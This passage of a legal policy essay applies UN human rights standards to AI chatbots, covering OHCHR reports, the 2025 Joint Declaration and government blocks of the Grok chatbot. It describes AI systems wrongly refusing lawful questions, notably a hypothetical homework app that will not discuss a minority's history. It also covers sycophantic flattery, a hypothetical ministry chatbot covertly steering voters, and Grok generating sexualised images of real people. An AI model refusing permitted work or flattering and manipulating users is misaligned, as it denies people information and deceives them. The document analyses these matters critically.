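4. Provide appeals and remedies. Users need an effective way to contest decisions, and independent courts should have the last word on what is lawful.
5. Involve civil society and experts in designing and evaluating regulation.

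OHCHR cited Vietnam's 2019 cybersecurity law, which prohibits "distorting history", as an example of a bad law. To enforce it, an official has to decide which version of history is correct. A law about process might instead require a platform to tell a historian that it has demoted her posts, and why. Officials could enforce that requirement without taking a position on history. States will still restrict some content, such as images of child abuse, and the second action applies most of the three-part test to those restrictions.

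Most of this repeats Kaye. The call for people to review "complex" decisions is weaker than his position in 2019, when he wanted people involved whenever a company automated the enforcement of its hate speech rules. It also works only if a company can tell in advance which decisions are complex. In May 2021, Instagram blocked hashtags about the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem because an organisation under US sanctions has a similar name. Facebook called this an error, but a program that matches names would not have flagged it as complex.

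Hicks also doubted that software was an answer to racism. England's Black footballers had received a wave of online abuse that week, and people were calling for quicker legislation. According to OHCHR (2021), a filter broad enough to block some of that abuse would undoubtedly block too much other speech. Hicks cited research in which common hate speech detectors were 1.5 times more likely to flag posts by Black people than those by white people. A law that pushed platforms to filter more could therefore silence some of the people it was meant to protect.

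### Expression in the 2021 privacy report

Two months later, OHCHR published *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021, A/HRC/48/31). It mostly concerns the use of AI by police, welfare offices and employers, but paragraphs 34 to 36 deal with information online. There, OHCHR points out that the systems that rank and remove posts depend on constant profiling of users and the people they know. Profiling can also put people in danger. Platforms have recommended violent abusers and their victims to each other as possible friends.

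OHCHR uses the rapporteurs' reasoning in a milder form, which will make it easier for governments to accept but less useful to their critics. Khan wrote that certain ranking and targeting techniques "contravene" the right to freedom of opinion. OHCHR cites that paragraph, along with one of Kaye's, but says only that curation by very powerful companies "raises concerns" about people's capacity to form opinions. Kaye told States not to require filters at all, whereas OHCHR warns that such requirements could spread the use of AI without regard for its severe effects on privacy and expression.

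OHCHR's report gives little support to the argument that a company must justify every refused answer under Article 19(3). In paragraph 38, OHCHR says that the requirements of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality "must be consistently applied to AI technologies", which, read literally, would include a company's chatbot. But paragraph 39 works through the test only for States, and paragraph 11 gives companies their usual responsibility to avoid infringing people's rights.

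### The B-Tech Project and its papers on generative AI

OHCHR started B-Tech to get States and technology companies to use the Guiding Principles. In a 2022 report, OHCHR says the project is meant to clarify what each is responsible for and give them practical guidance. The project's papers cover States' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect rights, and access to remedies. OHCHR also runs a "community of practice" in which technology companies learn from one another.

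In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, B-Tech published three papers on generative AI, following six months of research and consultation. UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) lists a main paper on responsible development and deployment, a taxonomy of human rights harms and an overview of company practice. B-Tech's main recommendation is that companies and governments concentrate on AI's effects on internationally agreed human rights. This gives outsiders a fixed standard for comparison, because a company can define "safety" or "responsible AI" to suit its product but cannot amend the Covenant.

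B-Tech wants States to use a "smart mix" of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. It pays particular attention to companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. B-Tech argues that if these developers carry out thorough human rights due diligence, companies further along the chain will have a better basis for managing their own risks.

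According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024), B-Tech led the work with support from the Initiative itself, the business consultancy BSR, and Shift, a non-profit centre that specialises in the Guiding Principles. The Initiative's members include technology companies, and BSR's members are businesses. Their involvement probably made the advice more practical, but it may also have made B-Tech less likely to tell companies to abandon a profitable product.

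The taxonomy lists ten rights or groups of rights that generative AI may harm. It puts freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion under one heading, and freedom of expression and access to information under another, following the division in Article 19 between opinion and expression. For example, a chatbot that secretly steered its users towards a political party would fall under the first heading, while one that withheld the party's manifesto from people who asked for it would fall under the second.

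Naming access to information is useful because most people use chatbots to find things out and may never publish the answers. But even if a refusal damages someone's access to information, listing that harm does not establish that the person has a right to the answer.

### Who is responsible when a model refuses

Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility depends on its part in the harm. If its own actions cause the harm, it should stop them and provide a remedy. If it contributes to harm alongside others, it should end its own part, press the others to end theirs and cooperate in the remedy. A company may also be "directly linked" to harm that a business partner causes in connection with the company's products, even if the company did not contribute. It should then use whatever influence it has, but it is not expected to provide a remedy.

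Generative AI complicates this because so many businesses take part. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* divides them into suppliers of data and other resources, foundation model developers, downstream developers who adapt the models, and deployers who offer the finished product. Individual users are at the end of the chain. BSR's *Human Rights GenAI Value Chain Presentation* notes that one company can have several of these roles, citing OpenAI as a supplier, developer and deployer.

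Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests that might stir up ethnic hatred, and the model learns to treat any mention of one minority as a warning sign. An education company uses the model to build a homework app. A fourteen-year-old girl asks the app why the government deported everyone in her grandparents' village in 1949. No law forbids her question, but the app replies that it cannot discuss sensitive subjects. It readily answers questions about what the majority suffered in the same period.

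OHCHR's 2012 guide to the Guiding Principles defines an adverse impact as one that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. Dvoskin's argument about platforms suggests the objection that nobody has a right to an answer from a private company's product. The objection is weaker here because the refusals single out a minority. A hotel need not open a restaurant, but if it does, it should not turn away guests because of their ethnicity.

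The setting affects how serious the harm is. OHCHR staff told the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, that the implications of generative AI depend on the tool, the sector and conditions in the country, such as the rule of law. If the school's textbooks also leave out the deportation, the app may have been the girl's best chance of learning about it. She has lost much less if the town library has books on the subject.

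The following table applies the Principles to three ways in which the refusals might arise.

| Origin of the refusals | Developer | Education company |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's training makes the model refuse | Causes the harm | Contributes if it ignored the problem; otherwise directly linked |
| The education company instructs the model to avoid "ethnic topics" | Directly linked; contributes if it encouraged such broad instructions | Causes the harm |
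| The model is overcautious, and a vague instruction makes it refuse | Contributes | Contributes |

The first row is open to argument. OHCHR counts deployment among a technology company's own activities, along with design, development and sale. The education company chose the model and offered it to children, so it arguably contributed to the harm even if it suspected nothing. Its position certainly gets worse once parents complain. In 2017 advice about banks, OHCHR said that a company directly linked to a harm may come to contribute to it if it knows about it and fails to take reasonable steps. The same reasoning should apply to a company that keeps selling the app without asking the developer to correct the model.

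The girl has no responsibility under the Principles, which address States and businesses and are meant to protect her. But a publisher that used the same model to draft a history textbook would be responsible if it printed a chapter that left out the deportation, because checking the book is the publisher's job.

Users can also do harm. If a man asks a chatbot for a leaflet against the minority and hands it out, a court would judge him as the speaker under the Rabat factors. The developer might have contributed to the harm by releasing the model without reasonable safeguards. If the man bypassed good safeguards, the developer is more plausibly only linked to the harm. A developer that fears responsibility for the leaflet has a reason to make the model more cautious, which may leave the girl's question unanswered.

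### What due diligence leaves undecided

The developer could have found the problem before launch by testing the model on, say, 200 lawful questions about the history of each of ten communities. In this invented example, the model refuses 6 of the 200 questions about each of nine communities and 82 of those about the tenth. After retraining, it refuses only 8 questions about the tenth community, but it complies with 15 out of 1,000 requests for abuse of that minority, up from 5. Any developer that adjusts a model's caution may have to choose between refusing more lawful questions and complying with more abusive requests.

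Under the Guiding Principles, the developer should consult the minority, decide what to do, track the results and report on them. The Principles do not specify whether the extra answers are worth the extra abuse. Members of the minority may disagree with each other about this, since historians among them may want every question answered while people who have recently been attacked may prefer the stricter model.

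Two companies can therefore both carry out due diligence and reach opposite results. For example, a teacher might ask a model to write the argument that a denier of the deportation would make, so that her class can rebut it. One company might consult survivors' families and program its model to refuse, while another might consult history teachers and let its model answer.

The Principles also say that companies unable to address every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. A single refused question looks trivial beside a death threat, so companies will tend to rank refusals last. Refusals should rank higher when a company considers them together. OHCHR's privacy report notes that small error rates can have large effects when a system operates at scale. For example, a model that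 wrongly refuses one question in a thousand will wrongly refuse a million out of a billion.

OHCHR has good reason not to list the answers that models must give. Governments would soon propose additions, and this would be the kind of content regulation that OHCHR warned against in 2021. But it could still state plainly that refusing lawful questions may be an adverse impact on access to information, and ask developers to publish refusal rates by subject and language. The girl's parents could then use the developer's figures to show that the model treats her people's history differently, without testing it themselves.

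### From companies to governments, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, OHCHR reported to the Human Rights Council on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies, with a focus on AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*, the report recommended that States require due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, and that companies set up effective ways for people to complain. It also addressed investors, who can press a developer for changes that its customers cannot demand. The report covered discrimination, privacy and working conditions, including those of the people who label data for AI.

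The same year, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a group of independent experts separate from OHCHR, examined States and businesses that buy or deploy AI they did not develop. These include the education company and any public education authority that buys the app for its schools. A public authority also has obligations under the Covenant, in addition to any responsibilities under the Principles.

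OHCHR addressed the State's role in a report published on 18 June 2026. University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) notes OHCHR's view that States' own obligations had received comparatively little attention. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, OHCHR wants governments to write human rights safeguards into contracts with AI suppliers, publish impact assessments and keep public registers of the systems they use. It also wants people to be able to contest decisions made with AI and have a person review them. OHCHR also wants due diligence to cover harms that build up across a group. This would apply to a pattern of refusals that no single pupil could detect.

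If the girl's school is public, these recommendations would help her more than the B-Tech papers do. Her parents could look up the app in the register, read the assessment and ask the authority to justify buying it. If the app came from a private tutor, they would depend on the company's goodwill or whatever national law required.

OHCHR says that under the precautionary principle, States should refrain from using AI, or prohibit it, where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. This is sensible for its examples of law enforcement, border management, welfare and military systems, where a wrong decision can put someone in prison or cut off their income. Governments need to take care when applying the recommendation to speech. Applied to a chatbot, the principle would let a government ban the product until the company proved it safe, whereas Article 19(3) places the burden on the government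 to show that a restriction is necessary.

### The resolutions of July 2026

On 6 July 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolutions on freedom of expression and on disinformation, both without a vote. Canada and a core group of other States presented the resolution on expression, and the European Union welcomed its stronger language on online manipulation and on repression across borders. Media Rights Agenda reports that governments acknowledged AI's benefits for access to information and media pluralism, and the dangers of profiling, bias and synthetic media. They condemned blocking communication platforms to disrupt access to information online.

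Forty governments, most of them European, submitted the UN Human Rights Council's *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026). They express concern about false or manipulated information that someone deliberately creates and spreads to deceive people, either to cause harm or for personal, political or financial gain. This wording restores the requirement of intent that Khan dropped from her 2025 definition. A scandal invented by a chatbot would therefore not count unless a person used the story to deceive others. But because gain is an alternative to harm, a lie told for money would qualify even if it hurt nobody.

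The sponsors say that countering disinformation must not become a pretext for censorship, and that restrictions must comply with "the principles of legality and necessity". That phrase omits the requirement of a legitimate aim, though the sponsors also require compliance with human rights law in general. The omission is unfortunate in a text about disinformation, because preventing falsehood is not on the closed list of legitimate aims. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* (2026) adds proportionality in its account of the adopted resolution, but also omits legitimate aim.

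On AI, governments encourage tools that show where content came from, such as watermarks and labels, "where technically feasible and appropriate". They also invite States to encourage social media companies to review their business models and ranking's role in spreading disinformation, as Khan had urged since 2021. In paragraph 11 they call on States and, "where applicable", companies and others to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. They do not define "undue risks", so a ministry that disliked a chatbot's answers about its president could describe them as such a risk, but it would still have to pass the three-part test before blocking the service.

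The disinformation resolution asks OHCHR for a comprehensive study for the Council's sixty-seventh session, when the study on emerging threats to expression is also due. OHCHR is to examine how people use AI to spread disinformation, including through synthetic media, automated systems, coordinated campaigns and foreign interference, and to propose safeguards. It will consult the Special Rapporteur, now Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, on both studies. It can also draw on an expert workshop on disinformation that it held in June 2025 and reported on to the Council in early 2026.

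Both requests describe AI mainly as a source of danger, and neither mentions systems that refuse to answer. The instruction to propose safeguards still gives OHCHR a reason to study refusals. If a State fined developers for every false statement their models made about an election but not for unhelpful refusals, the cheapest way to avoid fines would be to make the models decline all questions about elections, and a voter who asked when the polls closed would get no answer.

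## The 2025 Joint Declaration on AI and freedom of expression

On 24 October 2025, Irene Khan and three regional counterparts adopted the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. It deals more directly with generative AI than any of the reports that Khan or Kaye wrote alone. It also gives a fuller account of AI than the July 2026 request for two OHCHR studies, in which governments asked mostly about the dangers.

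### Who issues joint declarations

Khan's co-signatories hold similar mandates at regional bodies. Jan Braathu is the Representative on Freedom of the Media of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Pedro Vaca is the special rapporteur of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, part of the Organization of American States, and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy Sonoo is the special rapporteur of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

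These mandates have issued a joint declaration every year since 1999. In *The Joint Declarations on Freedom of Expression* (2022), the legal scholar Parmar writes that two non-governmental groups, ARTICLE 19 and the Centre for Law and Democracy, convene the experts, set a timetable and draft texts, while the experts choose the subject, discuss the drafts and take responsibility for the result. In 2025 the experts also held a public consultation, to which the digital rights group Derechos Digitales responded with *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025). Unlike the 2019 declaration, the AI declaration does not credit ARTICLE 19 or the Centre for Law and Democracy, although a director of ARTICLE 19 moderated the launch, according to IPI's *Launch of the Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression* (2025).

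The declarations carry some weight because four experts with separate mandates agree on them, and because courts have found them useful. In 2004 the mandate holders recognised a right of access to information held by public bodies. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights recognised it in 2006, the European Court of Human Rights in 2009 and the UN Human Rights Committee in 2011. In 2016 the European Court cited the 2004 declaration when it ruled that Hungary had wrongly refused to give an NGO information about public defenders.

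No State has ratified a joint declaration, and its signatories, unlike the Human Rights Committee, do not monitor a treaty. The OSCE publishes the AI declaration with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily endorse it. A court can therefore quote a declaration and rule the other way. In *Delfi v Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights quoted the experts' 2005 view that people should not normally be liable for online content they did not write. It then ruled that ordering a news portal to pay damages for offensive comments on its site did not violate the portal's freedom of expression.

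The experts also sometimes go beyond existing law. Since 2002 they have called on States to abolish all criminal defamation laws, whereas the Human Rights Committee asks States only to consider doing so. Parmar, whose paper the OSCE's media freedom office commissioned, regards this boldness as a strength but accepts that it may confuse people about what treaties require. Anyone relying on the AI declaration has to check whether each sentence restates the Covenant or proposes something new.

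### Flattery and persuasion

The experts begin with the benefits of AI. Generative AI can explain a complicated subject in plainer words or another language, and it gives minorities and dissenters new means of expressing themselves. Speech-to-text tools help disabled people take part in public life. Article 19(2) covers such uses. For example, if a refugee dictates a complaint in Dari and has a chatbot turn it into formal German, the complaint is still the refugee's own.

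The 2025 Joint Declaration says that using AI to moderate content can help platforms detect incitement, harassment and deepfakes, but can also lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship. It does not specify how much over-removal is acceptable, so it adds little to what Kaye wrote in 2018.

A newer concern in the 2025 Joint Declaration is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and mirror their beliefs. For example, a chatbot might praise the judgement of a man who calls his city's new tram a waste of money and list the cost overruns, then praise the judgement of his neighbour who thinks the tram was long overdue and list the passenger numbers. Every fact in both answers may be true, and nobody has removed or demoted any content. The Joint Declaration calls such behaviour deceptive and says that it undermines "the right to accurate and pluralistic information". "Pluralistic"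 is the more useful adjective here because each user lacks the facts given to the other.

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with the user's opinion, whereas a persuasive one uses what it has learned about the user's habits to lead them towards a different opinion, perhaps over months. The declaration places sycophancy under access to information and personalised persuasion under freedom of opinion. The distinction matters because, of the two rights, only the right to hold opinions is absolute. Sycophancy might also affect freedom of opinion, since the right to hold an opinion includes the right to change it under General Comment 34, and people who hear only praise for their existing views have less reason to change them.

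### What would breach the absolute right?

The Joint Declaration states that where AI undermines "human autonomy or creativity", it "unacceptably intrudes" on the absolute right to form opinions without non-consensual interference and manipulation. Kaye was more tentative in 2018. He asked that users have at least "knowledge, choice and control", but left open what would violate the right.

Read literally, the sentence in the 2025 Joint Declaration is far too broad. It would cover a student who becomes a worse poet because she has a chatbot write all her poems, even though she chose to use it and nobody has interfered with what she thinks. The declaration does not define autonomy, but the reference to consent suggests a narrower test, close to the one in Khan's own reports.

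Suppose a country is about to vote on whether to build a dam. The Yes campaign offers a chatbot under its own name. The chatbot adapts its arguments to what each voter tells it. This is canvassing, and a voter who dislikes it can close the window. A general-purpose chatbot flatters people who already support the dam, because its developer trained it on users' ratings and users rate agreement highly. The developer should correct this but is not trying to change anyone's vote.

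The energy ministry also runs a free chatbot, which people use for homework and tax questions. It secretly instructs the chatbot to identify users who are worried about their electricity bills and to work the dam's advantages into its answers for six weeks. The ministry wants to change a particular opinion, hides this aim and exploits private worries. That should count as a breach of Article 19(1) on any sensible reading, and the ministry could not cite an energy crisis as a defence, because the article has no exceptions.

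A company that did the same for a paying client would wrong its users just as badly, but since the Covenant binds only States, the legal question would be whether the State had done enough to protect them. A broad definition of interference is dangerous here because, if every flattering answer intruded on an absolute right, a government could claim a duty to supervise what chatbots tell people about politics without having to weigh that duty against anyone's freedom of expression. It is safer to apply the absolute right only to deliberate, hidden attempts to change what people think by bypassing their reasoning, and to deal with milder practices through disclosure rules and data protection.

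Even a clear breach would be hard to prove, because each user sees only their own conversations. The experts recommend that States set up bodies to test how generative AI affects expression and publish detailed findings. Such a body could ask the ministry's chatbot the same questions from accounts with different histories and compare the answers. When the State is suspected of the breach, outside groups would have to do the testing, which the experts encourage.

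### A right the machine cannot claim

The preamble's final clause, about how quickly the field is changing, ends by affirming that "human rights cannot be claimed by artificial intelligence". The experts do not return to this statement in their recommendations.

The view that AI systems have no right to freedom of expression accurately describes the Covenant, because the treaty derives its rights from the dignity of the human person. Under this view, a developer could not object that an order to retrain a model violates the model's own freedom of speech.

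Article 19 protects people's freedom to receive information whether or not the source has rights, so it can still apply to what a machine produces. An automatic air-quality monitor has no rights, and nobody writes its readings. But if a government blocked the website that publishes them while smoke covered the capital, it would be restricting residents' freedom to receive information and would have to justify the restriction under Article 19(3).

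The recommendations support this reading. The Joint Declaration says that when States respond to the risks of AI, any restriction on the right to seek, receive and impart information must meet the three-part test and should not lead to the illegitimate suppression of political commentary or satire. It makes no exception for AI-generated material. Such an exception would defeat much of the recommendation's purpose, since much of the regulation aimed at generative AI concerns its output.

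A law that forbids image generators to depict the president would affect all three freedoms in Article 19(2), because a cartoonist exercises all three by asking for a picture of him as the captain of a sinking ship, receiving it and posting it. The government would have to justify the ban by an aim on the closed list of permitted aims, and sparing the president ridicule is not one. A narrow law against passing off a fabricated video as genuine the night before an election would be easier to justify.

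In this recommendation, the experts assume that a restriction affects somebody's right, but they do not say whether a government restricts anyone's right when it makes a developer alter a model before anyone has used it. They also do not choose between competing theories of whose expression a chatbot's answer is. Their protection for satire is somewhat circular, because it forbids only the "illegitimate" suppression of "legitimate" expression.

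### Accuracy and the right to be wrong

The *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and “Fake News”, Disinformation and Propaganda* (2017), issued by holders of the same four mandates, stresses that the right to impart information "is not limited to 'correct' statements" and calls for the abolition of general bans on "false news" and "non-objective information". The 2025 declaration reaffirms that text but repeatedly calls for accuracy. It asks that AI development promote accurate information at every stage and that States ensure that information they provide with AI's help is "accurate, factual and verifiable".

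Asking this of a State is consistent with the 2017 text, which already said officials should take care that what they publish is reliable. If a tax office's chatbot gives someone the wrong filing date, the office should correct the error and cancel any resulting fine. The same advice is reasonable for developers, since people who ask a factual question usually want a true answer. There are exceptions, such as a debating coach who asks for the best possible speech arguing that the earth is flat.

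The phrase "right to accurate and pluralistic information" is harder to defend. Article 19(3) lets States restrict expression to protect the rights of others. If everyone has a right to accurate information, every false statement infringes somebody's right, and a State no longer has to show that the falsehood damages anything else. A ministry could fine a man for posting a chatbot's harmless mistake about the size of the harvest. The experts presumably did not intend this, since they repeat the three-part test. They could have avoided the problem by referring to a right to seek accurate information without obstruction.

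A riskier recommendation is that States use AI "in good faith" to counter disinformation and "other harmful expression", which the experts do not define and which could include a good deal of lawful speech. A health ministry can harmlessly use AI to publish the facts about a vaccine in twelve languages, but if it runs software over citizens' posts and tells platforms which ones to delete, it creates the over-removal that the experts warn about elsewhere. The experts should have repeated the mandate holders' 2017 view that a government can never justify imposing a filter that users do not control.

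### Training on journalism

At a meeting in Brussels in May 2025, Braathu criticised AI companies for training on journalism without permission, credit or payment, according to OSCE's *Joint statement on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025). Five months later, the four experts recommended that States' copyright and data protection rules make consent and compensation part of the basis for collecting training data. They also recommended that AI companies stop using media content, for instance in summaries, without consent, attribution or compensation.

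This could help to pay for the reporting that chatbots depend on, but a rule that requires consent also lets owners refuse. For example, a university might want to build a model in a language with thirty newspapers. If twenty-six agree, and the four that refuse include the only two that criticise the government, the model would learn about the country's politics mainly from uncritical newspapers.

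A strict consent rule would make it harder to achieve another of the experts' aims, linguistic diversity in AI. Topsy Sonoo pointed out in Brussels that most of the underlying models come from outside Africa and are weak in African languages. The declaration accordingly asks States to fund models that prioritise linguistic diversity and to make AI resources accessible to people working on minority languages. Payment also favours the largest companies, which can most easily afford licences, although the experts want to reduce their dominance.

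If a newspaper reports that a minister took money from a builder, a ban on any use of media content without consent might prevent a chatbot from summarising the allegation for a reader. Copyright generally protects the article's wording but leaves the facts free. Copyright law restricts what people may impart, so it must satisfy Article 19(3). States could require companies to pay for summaries that replace the article, while allowing quotation, the reporting of facts and non-commercial research. The experts do not mention any such exceptions.

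### Firmer with States, uneven with companies

The following table compares the main demands with those in Kaye's August 2018 report on AI.

| Subject | Kaye, 2018 | Joint declaration, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of companies | States should pursue schemes that require impact assessments and audits | States should require human rights due diligence at every stage, with outside scrutiny |
| Inspection | Companies should make all AI code fully auditable | Companies should publish their assessments and accept independent scrutiny of them |
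| Appeals | A person should review users' complaints | Every appeal should have a time limit; human oversight depends on the case |
| Figures on moderation | Companies should publish removals, challenges and successful challenges | Companies should explain clearly how they use AI; no list of figures |
| Investors | No recommendations | They should not fund AI companies without adequate human rights safeguards |

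The 2025 Joint Declaration gives States firmer instructions than before. According to Freedex, Kaye's April 2018 report favoured "smart regulation" that would help the public choose how to use online forums. The Joint Declaration tells States with jurisdiction over AI companies to introduce and enforce rules, and sets out the minimum those rules must contain. It also tells States not to permit uses of AI that "can clearly undermine" freedom of expression, at home or abroad. A government could cite that phrase to ban a chatbot unless it also applied the three-part test.

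The 2025 Joint Declaration asks less of companies in some places. Kaye wanted human review of all users' complaints, while the Declaration asks companies to offer human oversight of an appeal only when the content, the local conditions or the severity of the measure calls for more attention to context. A company has to recognise those cases in advance, as it does under OHCHR's call for people to review "complex" decisions. The time limit is an improvement, however.

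The experts add that users may still ask a court whether a company's measures are compatible with freedom of expression. This is bolder than Kaye's April 2018 report, which relied mainly on companies' own terms of service. A court can hear the user's claim only if national law gives people some right of expression against a private company. In the United States, for example, the constitutional guarantee of free speech restrains only the government.

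Liability is less clear than it was in 2017, when the mandate holders said companies should not be liable for third-party content unless they intervened in it or disobeyed an independent body's order to remove it. A developer cannot describe its chatbot's answers as somebody else's content as easily as a platform can describe its users' posts that way. The 2025 declaration says companies should comply with liability regimes but does not explain what a fair one for generated output would be.

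### AI and children

On 4 May 2026 the mandate holders adopted a further *Joint Declaration on the Right to Freedom of Expression*, which deals with children online and is more specific about AI-generated sexualised images of children. It says states must prohibit AI tools from creating and distributing these images, and should treat them as seriously as other child sexual abuse imagery. The prohibition applies when a tool creates an image, even if nobody posts it. It should pass the three-part test, because a law can define the images precisely, children's rights fall within the rights of others, and a warning label would not undo the harm.

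The experts also warn that children who rely too much on chatbots for advice and companionship may form distorted views of relationships and reality. They ask companies to prevent AI from generating harmful content and to build tools that encourage critical thinking. They do not define "harmful", and they count everyone under eighteen as a child. A seventeen-year-old who wants help arguing against her school's account of a war needs a tool that encourages critical thinking, but a cautious developer might classify her request as harmful and have the chatbot refuse it.

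## Blocked chatbots: is generated output protected by Article 19?

The best-documented cases of governments restricting a chatbot concern Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use Grok as a standalone service or tag its account in a post on the social network X, where everyone can read the reply. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of those replies after the authorities complained that they insulted the president. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. A court applying Article 19 to such orders has to decide whose freedom they restricted and whether they were justified.

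### Turkey's order against 50 posts

On 9 July 2025 the Ankara 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace ordered a block on 50 posts from Grok's X account. İFÖD, a Turkish association that tracks online censorship, records the decision (number 2025/8170) in its study *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*. X deleted some of the posts and hid the others from users in Turkey. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities objected to insults to President Erdoğan, to religious values and to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* traces the incident to a temporary change in Grok's filters that lifted restrictions on politically sensitive topics.

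The court did not ban the chatbot, and Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) notes that Grok was still accessible in the country afterwards. In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's whole X account, but X did not carry it out. The word "first" in the Global Voices title is also doubtful, since Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* lists four Grok posts blocked in February 2025, about a deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without taking the required exam.

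The July order rests on Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which lets judges block content to protect life, property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. The article is public, but few people could predict from it that a chatbot's rude answer would count as a threat to national security. Turkey's Constitutional Court has tried to confine Article 8/A to content that is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. İFÖD found that the criminal judgeships had not applied this standard in any of the 1,388 decisions they issued under the article from 2020 to 2025. İFÖD firmly opposes these blocks, but other lawyers can check its finding against the decisions. If judges ignore the main limit on a law, the law gives them the unfettered discretion that the legality condition forbids.

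The order also lacks a clear legitimate aim. Article 19(3) lists reputation, which would cover the president's, but the court relied on national security and public order, and 50 insults do not obviously endanger either. Atatürk died in 1938, so it is hard to identify a living person whose rights an insult to him would damage. Religious values are not on the list. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 accepts bans on disrespect for a religion only where the speech amounts to incitement under Article 20(2). If one of the 50 posts called for attacks on believers, a court could assess it under the Rabat factors, but the reported complaint was about insults.

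On necessity, the Committee holds that even heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, and that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. Blocking a post is milder than prosecuting someone, and the court named individual posts instead of closing the account, but it still had to show what harm the posts would do if they stayed up. A swear word from a chatbot contains no information about the president's conduct, so it can hardly damage his reputation. A fabricated story that he had taken a bribe would have been a better reason to block a post.

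The later Turkish orders are more worrying, although they received much less attention. In December 2025 an Istanbul court blocked Grok content together with 177 news reports and social media posts about alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister and his wife, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court*. Other orders in 2026 covered Grok posts about an academic appointment and allegedly fake diplomas. All these posts repeated or summarised claims about people in public life, and none was blocked for bad language. The courts treated them like journalism on the same subjects.

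### Indonesia, Malaysia and the undressing tool

The January 2026 blocks were a response to a much more serious harm. Users were giving Grok photographs of real people and having it remove their clothes, a function that RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, calls "digital undressing". Some of the images showed children.

Indonesia suspended access on 10 January, three days after announcing an investigation, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. The Malaysian regulator had already sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards. It found their replies inadequate, saying in a statement to the news agency Bernama that they "failed to address the inherent risks" in the tool's design. X had mostly offered to act on users' reports, which helps only after somebody has made the picture and the victim or someone else has found it.

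The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* reports that Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X confirmed at a meeting that it had put the necessary safeguards in place. Indonesia restored access on 1 February under continued supervision, after X gave the ministry a written commitment to concrete improvements, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The blocks lasted 12 and 22 days respectively.

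Indonesia is a party to the Covenant, but Malaysia has never ratified it, so Article 19 does not bind Malaysia as treaty law. A rapporteur can still hold Malaysia to the similar right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, as the UN usually does with States outside the Covenant. The comparison below therefore treats the test as law for Indonesia and as a standard for Malaysia.

Indonesia and Malaysia both had a published law to cite. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* identifies the Indonesian law as Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation, which requires providers to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. A company could easily foresee that this covers fake nude pictures of real people. But the article also prohibits material that causes public unrest, and a ministry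 could use that phrase against a chatbot that criticised the government. Malaysia relied on Section 233 of its 1998 communications law, which is similarly broad and covers some false and offensive content as well as obscenity. Both laws were clear enough for this case but would probably be too vague for one about political speech.

The aim is easy to accept, because the reasons Indonesia's ministry gave all concern the rights of others. *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that the ministry cited privacy, image rights and the psychological, social and reputational harm to the people in the pictures. The ministry would have needed a different argument, based on public morals, to suppress erotic pictures of invented adults.

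Necessity is the difficult condition, because most of what Grok produces has nothing to do with sex. A Malaysian student who used it to check her chemistry homework lost access, as did people who used it to undress their colleagues in photographs. General Comment 34 says that restrictions on websites and similar systems should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on a system are incompatible with Article 19(3). A narrower measure existed, since xAI could have stopped Grok from editing photographs of people, but neither government could do this itself. A government can order the company to do it and, if the company refuses, can fine it or block the whole service.

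This is why Malaysia's two notices matter. The regulator asked for the narrower measure, received two inadequate answers and only then blocked the service, which it called a "preventive and proportionate measure". xAI had restricted image generation to paying users in the meantime, but subscribers could still create undressed images of their colleagues. Indonesia acted faster, demanding an explanation from X at the same time as it cut off access. Given how quickly such images spread, three days may have been reasonable, but the ministry would have a better case if it had first told X what to switch off.

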